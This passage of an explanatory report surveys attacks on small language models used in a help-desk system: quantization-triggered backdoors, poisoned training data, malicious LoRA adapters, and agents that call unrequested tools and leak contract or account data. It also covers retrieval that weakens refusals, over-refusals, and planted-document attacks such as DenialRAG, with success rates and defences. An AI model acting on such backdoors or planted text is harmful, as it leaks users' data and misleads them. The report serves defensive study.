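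Each of the study's results comes from a single run, and the military messages were synthetic and based on templates, which may make the swap easier to learn. The paper gives NLLB's rate under INT8 as 56% in its main results and 84% in the transfer test without explaining the difference. Its INT4 and FP4 results are identical to three decimal places for all four models, so the two labels may refer to the same setting. The attacked translation models also lost 5 to 6 points on a standard quality score at full precision, so a strict buyer might have rejected them. In the political test, the "clean" training data was left-wing, so a shift to the right after compression does not show that the compressed model leans further right than the original.

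Changing the quantizer is also a weaker defence than these results suggest, because Dardini and colleagues prepared each file for only one quantizer. Egashira and colleagues' file worked in all nine k-quant types, and Liu and Yan prepared theirs for NF4, FP4 and INT8 together. In a small additional test, Liu and Yan's attack succeeded 87% of the time under AWQ, which they had not prepared for, but never under GPTQ. But GPTQ is not safe in general. When Egashira and colleagues designed their insecure-code attack for it, the share of a 1.5B model's code that was secure fell from 96% to 43%.

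### Repairing a file without knowing what is wrong with it

The simplest repair adds small random changes to the full-precision weights, so that some of them round differently. Egashira and colleagues found that this made the k-quant models write secure code again, but the right amount of noise depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B needed only a tenth as much as Qwen2.5 3B, and the larger amount noticeably reduced Llama's general ability. They found these amounts by trying several and measuring the security of the code, which a company can't do if it doesn't know what harm to look for.

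*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared repairs on four models of 1.5B to 3B parameters, using three published attacks. Without repair, jailbreaks succeeded on the compressed models 78% to 92% of the time. Adding a small amount of noise as a repair still left success rates as high as 48%, while ten times as much noise brought every rate below 6%.

The paper's own method, ReQOR, passes harmless prompts through the compressed model. At each layer component, it computes what the full-precision version would have produced from the same input. It then finds the main directions in which the two outputs differ and adds a small correction that restores the full-precision result along them. On the 2B and 3B models, this reduced jailbreak success to below 4%, or below 10% for a version of ReQOR that needs only about 3% more memory. The method requires no knowledge of the attack, but it does need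 a harmless full-precision file, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded only a GGUF file.

### Poisoned training data

A model can also contain a backdoor that its developer doesn't know about. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and an attacker can publish documents in the hope that some end up in the training data. This is called poisoning. Earlier work assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

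Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with a trigger phrase followed by random text. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

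The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, while 100 were not enough at any size. The 13B model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the 600M model. Being small therefore doesn't protect a model from poisoning, and on this evidence it doesn't make the model much easier to poison either.

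The study's main runs used about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, and the highest ratio was twice that, tested only on the 600M and 2B models. Developers often train released small models on far more. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment on a 6.9B model, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In its summary of the work, Anthropic adds that more harmful behaviours may be harder to plant than gibberish, and that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get their documents into the training data.

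The result is more directly relevant to a company that fine-tunes its own model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Belcak and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on logged calls, and customers write the requests in the help desk's logs. But the attacker in Souly's experiment wrote the answers as well as the requests. To poison the logs in the same way, a customer would first have to get the existing model to give harmful answers.

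### Other downloads, and evidence of real cases

The malicious file can also be a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises a model for one task. Many companies add these adapters to a base model they trust. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built adapters that give correct answers on the full-precision base and wrong ones in selected cases once the base is compressed. For example, a moderation adapter labels requests about a prohibited subject as safe after compression. The attacker changes nothing in the base model and does not need to know which quantizer the company uses.

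Some older model formats can also contain code that runs when the file is opened. Malware scanners can look for such code, but a backdoor in the weights contains none because it consists only of numbers.

Researchers demonstrated all the attacks described so far on models they had altered themselves. Liu and Yan do not claim that any public model contains such a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant. Li and colleagues cite an evaluation that found malicious files on several public model-sharing sites, among hundreds of thousands of hosted models. They do not report that any of these files was designed to change under quantization, so the finding cannot be used to estimate how common quantization-triggered backdoors are.

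### One file behind three agents

An agent can act on its own output, so it can do harm even if nobody believes or acts on what it writes. Liu and Yan altered six models of 1.5B to 9B parameters so that, once compressed, they would respond to a trigger phrase by calling a tool the user had not asked for, adding a planted marker to an otherwise correct call, or recommending a particular travel company. No model responded this way at full precision. After compression, each combination of model and action had a success rate between 76% and 100% with the most effective of three quantizers. In most cases the models did their normal work about as well as before.

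Suppose the help desk's company downloads such a file, tests it at full precision, then compresses it and uses it for the planner, the researcher and the writer. The customer with the wrong address on her March invoice sends a harmless message, and the planner handles it normally. The researcher looks up her contract and then opens her website, where an attacker has left the trigger phrase in a comment. The phrase could make the researcher send out the contract details through a tool that accepts web addresses. If the researcher's notes to the writer repeat the phrase, the writer could email the contract to the attacker, because it runs on the same weights.

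Liu and Yan's results support parts of this example. On the 9B model, a phrase in a tool's result triggered the harmful call in all 30 trials after compression, and never at full precision. In a simulated banking task, the compressed agent copied private account values into an outgoing transaction every time. Liu and Yan tested single agents and did not use GGUF. Egashira and colleagues did attack GGUF files, but without testing agents. Together, the results make it plausible that a shared GGUF model could misbehave in several agents at once, but neither study tested this.

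Sharing one file also means that a second agent may not catch the first one's failures. If the company adds a reviewer to check outgoing emails and builds it on the same file, the reviewer may fail on the same phrase. A compromised download affects every role that uses it, whereas an attacker who edits one agent's weights alters only that agent.

Some of these backdoors need no trigger phrase. In Egashira and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 23% of harmless requests when compressed with one common compression type. If each of the three agents refused at that rate independently, at least one would refuse in 1 − 0.77³, or about 54%, of tasks. Agents that share a model probably tend to refuse the same tasks, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. The 4B generator uses a different file, so simple questions would still get normal answers, which could make the fault harder to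 trace.

The table shows which checks on the file could detect each kind of backdoor.

| Check | Triggered by compression alone | Triggered by compression and a phrase | Planted through training data, with a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the file's checksum with the publisher's | No | No | No |
| Testing the full-precision file | No | No | Only if the test includes the phrase |
| Testing the compressed file | Yes, if the test covers the behaviour | Only if the test includes the phrase | Only if the test includes the phrase |
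| Comparing both versions on the same inputs | Yes, if the inputs bring out the behaviour | Only if the inputs include the phrase | Probably not, since both should behave alike |

A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether anyone has replaced the file since its publication. This helps detect tampering on an exposed server, but not a file that was malicious when the publisher released it. Inspecting the weights does not help much either. In Liu and Yan's attacked models, the statistics that might reveal tampering matched those of clean models to three or four significant figures.

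The most useful check is to repeat the safety tests on the exact compressed file the agents will run. Dardini and colleagues state that this would have exposed the harmful behaviour in all their experiments, none of which used a trigger phrase. Li and colleagues recommend testing the same inputs before and after compression, and repeating the comparison whenever the quantizer or its settings change. Liu and Yan would add a search for trigger phrases, but this can miss a phrase nobody thinks to try.

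Limits on what the agents can do would still help if every test missed the backdoor. Forcing tool calls into an approved format stopped Liu and Yan's models from calling the unwanted tool, but the attack that put planted text into otherwise correct calls still succeeded 100% of the time. The help desk therefore needs to check the values in each call as well as the format. Code that allowed the writer to email only the address on the customer's record would block the message that sends her contract to the attacker, but not a reply that gives her false information.

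## Retrieval without an attacker: lost answers and new unsafe ones

Retrieved passages can change how a model behaves even if the model has no backdoor and every passage is genuine. The help desk's 4B generator might get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without them, or answer a harmful question that it would have refused. Researchers have measured both effects, and their results for small models differ widely.

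### When the passage contains the answer

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tried to separate errors caused by retrieving the wrong passages from errors caused by a model's inability to use the right ones. The main experiment tested 4-bit versions of SmolLM2 360M and of Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B on 500 short factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The retriever searched 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia.

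Each model answered without retrieval, with passages from an ordinary embedding-based retriever, and in an "oracle" condition, where the top passage always contained the text of the correct answer. The main results cover only the 756 questions for which the collection held such a passage. For each model, Pandey called a question "known" if the model answered it correctly without retrieval, and "unknown" otherwise.

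Even with the oracle passage, the 7B model answered only 14.6% of its unknown questions correctly, the 3B model 12.8%, and the 1.5B model 10.0%. With ordinary retrieval, the 7B model reached 8.0%. On known questions, the 7B model's score fell from 100% to 48.8% with ordinary retrieval and to 58.4% with the oracle passage. The 360M model got every question wrong when its prompt contained passages, but it had known only 11 answers to begin with.

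Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how many questions the model already knows. For the 7B model, that share was 18.5%, so the net change with ordinary retrieval is

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 ≈ −3 points,

and with the oracle passage it is

0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 11.9 − 7.7 ≈ +4.2 points.

The same calculation with the oracle passage gives a gain of 4.0 points for the 1.5B model and 4.9 for the 3B model.

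Pandey concludes that the main limit is how the models use the text, not retrieval quality. But retrieval quality clearly matters too, because better passages turn a loss into a gain at all three sizes. Retrieval was also poor in this experiment. For about three-quarters of the 1,000 questions, none of the retriever's top five passages contained the answer, probably because the collection was so small.

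At the help desk, the model could answer far fewer questions without retrieval, because details such as the payroll office's extension aren't in public text. If the generator could answer 2% of the questions without retrieval and otherwise performed like the 7B model, ordinary retrieval would add about 6.8 points (0.98 × 8.0 − 0.02 × 51.2). Retrieval would then be worth having, but the help desk would still answer fewer than one question in ten correctly.

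Pandey also used automatic rules to sort 2,588 wrong answers from the oracle condition. In 61% of the 7B model's errors, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage. In another 24%, the model declined to answer or hedged, although the passage contained the answer. The 3B model, for instance, responded that it could not determine who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* from a passage that contained the composer's name.

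### How much of the loss comes from the test

The losses on known questions look worse than they are because of how Pandey defined the two groups. Without retrieval, a model by definition scores 100% on known questions and 0% on unknown ones, so any change to the prompt can only lower the first score and raise the second. Suppose a model answers 185 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a slight rewording makes it lose 30 of those answers and gain 30 others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but its score on known questions has fallen from 100% to 84%. Asking the known questions again in different words, without passages, would show how much of the 51.2-point loss comes from this effect.

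The net change avoids this problem because it equals the difference in overall accuracy, regardless of how the questions are grouped. For the 7B model, accuracy fell from 18.5% to about 15.5%. Pandey also found a drop of 6.5 points for a 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, so neither 4-bit compression nor the Qwen2.5 family can fully explain the harm from ordinary retrieval. The oracle test did not include Llama, however, so compression may have contributed to the low scores there.

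Pandey counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from capitals, articles and punctuation. A full sentence that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital therefore counted as wrong. Accepting such answers raises the 7B model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%, which is still low.

A passage may contain the answer string without answering the question. For example, one question asks which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, and a passage about a football match against Denmark would pass the string test. For HotpotQA, a matching passage may supply only one of the facts the model has to combine. Pandey removed the 15% of oracle passages with the lowest scores, and results changed by at most one point. This makes it less likely that a few bad matches caused the result, but it does not show that the remaining passages support the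 answers.

The default prompt told models to answer from the provided context, so that instruction may have caused some of the lost answers. To test this, Pandey told the 3B model to use the context only if it helped. Its accuracy on 200 questions rose from 12.0% to 12.5%, compared with 19.5% without retrieval, so the instruction explains little of that model's loss. However, Pandey tested only three prompts. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for RAG in Small Language Models* (2026) compared 24 prompts on questions that require several facts, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B ranged from 72.1% to 84.6%.

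### Better results in other tests

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) also tested Qwen2.5 7B, along with four other models of up to 14B parameters. On 1,000 harmless questions from the MIRAGE benchmark, Qwen's accuracy rose from 3.6% without documents to 82.4% with answer-bearing text, which suggests that it has no general inability to use retrieved text. With distracting passages mixed in, its accuracy fell to 24.1%, and accuracy fell just as sharply for the other four models. The mixed test also limited the amount of answer-bearing text, so the distractors may not account for the whole drop.

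*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) used a test closer to Pandey's. An and colleagues selected 445 questions from Natural Questions for which the answer string appeared in one of five retrieved paragraphs, and also scored by exact match. Five models of 7B to 8B parameters answered between 63.6% and 66.3% correctly, and Gemma 7B answered 42.5%. Pandey's 7B model reached about 23% in the oracle condition, over known and unknown questions together. An and colleagues searched all of English Wikipedia, so their paragraphs were more likely to come from an article on the right subject, which may explain much of the difference.

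Results for a newer model suggest the same. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same questions with passages from two sources: a small pool for each question, which usually contained the answer, and an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table converts their results into the shares that Pandey reports. Their scoring was more lenient than Pandey's because they accepted any answer that contained the reference string.

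| Model and questions | Passages | Unknown answers gained | Known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, both of Pandey's sets | Ordinary retrieval | 8% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both of Pandey's sets | Oracle | 15% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Wikipedia index | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | Pool | 58% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Wikipedia index | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Pool | 73% | 7% |

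With good passages, the 8B model lost few of the answers it knew. With the Wikipedia index it lost many more, but it gained enough others that its overall accuracy rose slightly. Larger models can also lose answers to retrieval. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 68.2% without retrieval to 61.6% with five Wikipedia passages. It lost about the same share of its known answers as the 8B model (23%), but it had known more, so its losses outweighed its gains.

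Much smaller models can also do well when the right document is in the prompt and the answer format is simple. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 2,350 multiple-choice questions from a day's news, most of which the tested models could not have learned in training. Adding the source article to the prompt raised accuracy from 44.2% to 94.1% for Gemma 3 4B and from 43.6% to 93.6% for Phi-4-mini (3.8B), but only from 31.1% to 59.1% for Gemma 3 1B. Choosing one of four options is easier than writing an answer, so these figures probably overstate how well a 4B generator would answer help-desk questions.

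Size alone does not predict which models benefit from retrieval. *Benchmarking Small Language Models and Small Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could judge the severity of system log entries. With retrieval, accuracy rose to 88.1% for Qwen3-0.6B and 95.6% for Qwen3-4B, but Qwen3-1.7B fell from 43.3% with a few fixed examples to 29.0%. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning (3.8B) got every entry wrong and took more than three minutes per entry.

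These results contradict Pandey's claim that models of this size cannot use retrieved text. They support the narrower claim that some small models lose answers when the passages are poor. The only way to find out whether a model does is to compare its accuracy with and without the passages.

### Training for retrieval, and retrieving less often

Pandey suggests, as one remedy, training small models specifically to use retrieved text. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) describes B1ade-1B, a 1B model trained by reinforcement learning on passages paired with questions. The training used 723 million tokens, far fewer than ordinary pretraining requires. The model scored 81.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly little-known subjects, and 65.8% on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, but only 51.1% on FEVER, a fact-checking test.

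A company can also keep its existing model and add a LoRA adapter. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) offers several for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B. One is trained to detect whether the passages contain enough information to answer. Another finds citations for each sentence of a finished reply, including replies from other models, so the help desk could use it to check its 4B generator's replies. The adapter would also be one more downloaded file to test after compression.

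Selective retrieval fetches passages only when the model seems unsure. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) describes a version for multiple-choice questions. The model first answers without retrieval, and the system compares the probabilities of its two most likely options. If the gap reaches a threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise it fetches five documents and asks again. A model that is confidently wrong therefore never receives the document that could correct it.

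Selective retrieval can still capture much of the benefit with fewer retrievals. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B gained 17.8 points on TriviaQA when it always received passages, and 9.1 points when it received them only for the quarter of questions it was least confident about. Retrieving for a random quarter would be expected to gain about 4.4 points, so selecting by confidence added about 4.7.

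Dong and colleagues systematically compared confidence-based selection with the best simple rule that used the same number of passages on average. They measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's first answer. When the system could fetch an average of only half a passage per question, confidence-based selection scored 1.0 to 7.5 points higher in all seven tests on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. When the system could fetch more, confidence-based selection gained little on the pools, where passages rarely spoil an answer. It kept a clear advantage only in some of the Wikipedia tests, reaching 5.1 points for the 8B model on TriviaQA.

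The first answer also takes time. In Dong and colleagues' measurements, it took nearly as long as an answer with one passage, so a system that chooses between no passage and one saves time only if it skips retrieval for most questions. That would rarely happen at a help desk where most questions concern the company itself. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) argues that small models should always search because their stored knowledge is too limited to rely on. Its fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B did worse on HotpotQA when it answered from memory whenever it was most confident.

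Retrieval can weaken a model's refusals. A selective retrieval system that keeps the model's confident first answers may also preserve its refusals, but Dong and colleagues did not test this.

### Harmless passages and harmful answers

In April 2025, An and colleagues tested whether a carefully chosen document collection makes a model safer by giving it reliable text to work from. They used 11 models and 5,592 harmful questions in 16 categories. Each model answered the questions once without retrieval and once with five paragraphs of English Wikipedia selected by a word-matching retriever. In a further run, the models could use their own knowledge as well as the paragraphs, which made almost no difference. The researchers used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to assess the responses.

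Eight of the 11 models gave clearly more unsafe responses with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's unsafe response rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of categories in which it gave unsafe responses rose from seven to all 16. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rarely gave unsafe responses with or without retrieval, and two small models, Gemma 7B and Zephyr 7B. The table shows the unsafe response rates for the six models under 10B.

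| Model | Without retrieval | With safe paragraphs | With at least one unsafe paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

With safe paragraphs, the rate also rose for large models, from 1.8% to 6.9% for Llama 3 70B and from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o.

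An and colleagues examined three possible explanations. One is that retrieval amplifies a model's existing weaknesses. The ranking of models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same with retrieval, and many of the questions that produced unsafe responses without retrieval also did so with it. But the two Llama models gave almost no unsafe responses without retrieval, so amplification cannot be the whole explanation.

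Harmful answers in the retrieved paragraphs were too rare to account for most of the increase. Two models and a manual check found such an answer in only 5.3% of the retrieved sets, although these sets were much more dangerous than the others, as the last column of the table shows. For Llama 3 8B, 82% of the unsafe responses followed paragraphs that were all safe.

In some of these cases, the model put harmless information to a harmful use. Llama 3 8B refused to write a guide to escaping the police in a car chase, but wrote one when given five harmless paragraphs, including some on the history of car chases. It presented a police tracking method as a way to evade pursuit. Most of the guide's other points were not in the paragraphs, so they came from the model's own knowledge, although the prompt had told it to use only the documents. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) reports a similar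 pattern in agents that search the web, where the harmful content came from the model, not the web page.

An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses plain questions, does not carry over well to a prompt that asks for a summary of sources. They did not test this directly by training a model to refuse in this setting. A single paragraph was enough to change the models' behaviour, and adding more tended to increase the rate of unsafe responses.

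The third explanation is that models differ in how well they use documents. Gemma 7B seemed unaffected by retrieval, but its low rate of unsafe responses partly reflects poor reading. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, often because it wrongly concluded that the information was missing. Similarly, some small models had low rates of unsafe responses in the jailbreak tests because they were too weak to follow the attack.

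Part of the overall increase may also come from the judge. Llama Guard 2 agreed with the HarmBench classifier on 85% of responses, and a summary of an article about malware is harder to judge than a short refusal. Judging errors seem unlikely to account for the whole rise from 0.3% to 9.2%, but the size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) tested Gemma models across a wider range of sizes, from 1B to 27B, both as plain models and as agents with access to retrieval. Larger models were generally safer, but models of every size were less safe as agents. Agents differ from plain models in more than their access to documents, so these tests don't show that the retrieved text caused the whole decline.

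Retrieval also made some attacks harder. An and colleagues used GCG and another gradient-based method to prepare jailbreaks for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 without documents. Most failed when the prompt included retrieved paragraphs. Jailbreaks prepared with paragraphs in place worked better, but adding the attack text to a question changed which paragraphs the retriever returned, and this reduced their success. An attacker who has downloaded the generator but does not know the help desk's documents would face the same difficulty, though they could still ask a plain harmful question without such preparation.

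### Separating the document from its topic

An and colleagues used whatever their retriever returned, so they could not control how closely each paragraph matched the question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied the documents themselves. In their main safety test, published in September 2026, they asked each of 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no document, with a Wikipedia article that contained the harmful answer, with articles on the same topic without the answer, and with unrelated harmless articles. They counted a response as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

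All five models gave the most unsafe responses when the article contained the answer. The researchers separately measured whether a response supplied the correct harmful information. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share that did rose from 15.9% without documents to 82.9% with that article, about the same as its 82.4% accuracy on harmless questions. Any safety training the model had received did little to stop it from repeating a harmful answer in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B supplied the harmful answer less often, 41.3% of the time, compared with 87.8% accuracy on harmless questions. Ministral 3 8B supplied the harmful answer 90.7% of the time.

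The results for articles on the same topic only partly support An and colleagues. Qwen2.5 7B gave noticeably more unsafe responses with these articles than with none, and Phi-4 (14B) gave slightly more. Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B returned to roughly their rates without documents, or lower. Some of Qwen2.5 7B's unsafe responses began by stating that the documents lacked the information, then gave harmful advice anyway.

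The choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement. An and colleagues included requests to write guides and speeches, which a model can fulfil from general knowledge. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out such requests and asked for specific facts from particular articles, so a model that lacked the fact could provide less. The two studies also tested different models, and newer safety training may work better when the prompt contains documents. Neither study tested these explanations.

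Unrelated articles produced the fewest unsafe responses in every model, so a longer prompt alone does not seem to weaken safety training. But many of the refusals in that condition cited missing information and did not object to the request. If the help desk's generator declines a harmful question only because the index has no relevant document, it may answer the same question after somebody adds one. A company testing its system should therefore record the reason for each refusal as well as the number of refusals.

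Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved passages can also make models refuse harmless questions. At the help desk, an employee who asks how to report a suspicious email might get no answer because the retriever has also returned a security manual that describes malware in detail. A test that uses only harmful questions would miss this loss of availability.

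An and colleagues recommend safety training on tasks that involve retrieved documents. A company that uses somebody else's model usually cannot redo that training, but it can run its own safety tests with passages in the prompt. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also suggest filtering the questions, the passages and the replies. A filter on the passages would not have stopped the car-chase guide, because every passage was harmless. The help desk would also need to check what its generator writes.

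## False documents planted in the search index

Genuine passages can make a small model less accurate or less safe, and anyone who can write to the collection can add false ones. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds documents to make the system give an answer the attacker chose. The attacker needs no access to the retriever or the generator, and at the help desk, adding one wiki page could be enough.

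### Two conditions for success

A planted document must meet two conditions, which Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set out in a survey of the field. The retriever must place the document among the few passages that reach the prompt. The generator must then prefer it to the other passages and to its own parametric knowledge. The chance of success is therefore

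P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted given retrieved).

Suppose the company's wiki gives the web address where staff reset their passwords, and an attacker adds a page with a different address. The company is choosing between two generators, A and B, which would use the same retriever. The retriever returns the false page for 60% of the ways employees phrase the question. When the page is in the prompt, A repeats the false address 90% of the time and B 50%. The attack therefore succeeds 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time with A and 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% with B.

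A retriever that returned the false page only 10% of the time would reduce these rates to 9% and 5%. If one study tested generator A with this retriever and another tested generator B with the old one, A would have the lower rate, and readers who compared only the final rates would wrongly conclude that A resists false documents better.

### From five documents to one

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) presents its attack as the first of its kind against RAG. The attack added five false texts for each target question to a database of millions of texts, and the system gave the attacker's answer 90% of the time.

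If a retriever returns five passages, five planted ones can take every place, leaving none with the correct answer. Fewer may be enough. In tests reported in *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), a one-document version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 25% to 73% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that PoisonedRAG works only when the false texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer.

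The DenialRAG attack, published in August 2026, plants a single document of at most 100 words. The attacker knows the question, its correct answer and the false answer, but nothing about the system or the other documents. Earlier one-document attacks mostly avoided mentioning the correct answer, since it might activate the model's own knowledge. DenialRAG names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. For example, one question was about the number of episodes in a season of the television series *Chicago Fire*, which is 23. The planted passage gave 24 and attributed the figure of 23 to older summaries that had counted a two-part finale as one episode.

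When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model often follows the passage if it is coherent and sounds authoritative. Developers usually want this, because a company's documents may be newer than the model's training data. DenialRAG exploits this tendency by adding a denial that explains the contradiction. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial and left only the false claim, the attack's average success on four models fell by 17 points.

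### Results on eight models

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with four other one-document attacks on eight models from four vendors. PoisonedRAG asserts the false answer, AuthChain supports it with invented expert citations, and CorruptRAG presents it as newer information. PIA-direct inserts blunt text that is close to a command.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO (a set of search queries). They kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The table shows success rates averaged over the three sets.

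| Model | DenialRAG | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | PoisonedRAG, one document | PIA-direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 85% | 77% | 67% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 79% | 72% | 53% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 73% | 80% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 60% | 77% | 47% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 52% | 46% | 34% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 63% | 84% | 54% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 38% | 79% | 41% | 55% |
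| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 44% | 52% | 43% | 37% |

DenialRAG succeeded most often against Mistral 7B, on 89% of the Natural Questions set, 94% of HotpotQA and 86% of MS-MARCO. PIA-direct was much less effective against Mistral than against Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. Each average has a margin of error of up to about 6 points, so the one-point gap between Llama's two highest rates is too small to be meaningful.

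These figures mostly reflect how readily each model adopts a false answer. In a further test on Natural Questions, the researchers always put the false passage in the prompt. With five passages, the rates for Mistral and Llama were the same as in the main test, so the retriever in the main test must have found the false document almost every time. Adding genuine passages did little to weaken the attack. With 19 of them in the prompt, DenialRAG still succeeded 93% of the time on Mistral and 83% on Llama. Small models that overlook answers in genuine passages can evidently still follow a planted one, perhaps because it answers the question directly.

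Zhurekbay and colleagues call the first four models in the table "cost-tier" and the last four "frontier". DenialRAG's average success rate fell from 84% on the cost-tier models to 53% on the frontier models, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 77% to 65%. The researchers suggest that stronger models check passages against their own knowledge more often. A denial gives such a model a specific claim to check, but a model cannot tell from old knowledge alone whether a fact has since changed. This explanation fits the results for GPT-5.5, which resisted DenialRAG far better than CorruptRAG, but does not explain why GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to all five attacks.

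If the explanation is right, a stronger model would probably have less of an advantage at the help desk. Public models are unlikely to have learned the address of the company's password page, so even GPT-5.5 would have little to check the false page against.

### Defences that depend on the generator's judgement

Five published defences had very different effects on small and large models. All of them act after the false document has entered the collection. The table gives DenialRAG's success rate against each defence, again averaged over the three question sets, for three of the six models that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested with these defences.

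| Defence | What it does | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% | 86% | 69% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before the search | 81% | 78% | 60% |
| InstructRAG | Tells the generator to judge passages critically | 87% | 79% | 22% |
| AstuteRAG | Asks the generator to reconcile the passages with its own knowledge | 79% | 48% | 8% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters the passages and removes inconsistent ones | 56% | 51% | 41% |
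| RobustRAG | Gets answers from separate groups of passages and takes a vote | 24% | 26% | 20% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG rely on the generator to recognise a false passage. Both protected GPT-5.2 well, but InstructRAG barely helped the two small models and AstuteRAG barely helped Mistral. Using a recent model does not guarantee protection either, since AstuteRAG left DenialRAG's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-flash almost unchanged at 51%.

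RobustRAG worked about equally well on all three models. It generates a separate answer from each group of passages, so a single false document can corrupt only one answer, which the others can outvote. Voting protects less well if the attacker plants several documents. Zhurekbay and colleagues report only attack success, so their results don't show how many correct answers are lost through voting.

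### What happens after the first search

Zhurekbay and colleagues passed the retriever's top five results directly to the generator, but many working systems first run the results through a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and keeps the best few. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a pipeline that cut documents into short chunks, then retrieved and reranked the chunks.

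Without these stages, PoisonedRAG succeeded 84% to 93% of the time across six models and three question sets, compared with 12% to 17% in the full pipeline. If the generators adopted the false answer as often as before when the false text was in the prompt, that text must have reached the prompt only about a sixth as often.

Splitting a document into chunks can separate the false claim from the words that make it match the question. To measure this, Nie and colleagues divided the similarity score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. For PoisonedRAG documents split into 128-character chunks, the median ratio was 0.32, well below the 0.70 needed to survive reranking reliably. But 128 characters is only about 20 words. With 512-character chunks, the median was about 0.7, so chunking probably gives much less protection to systems that use longer passages.

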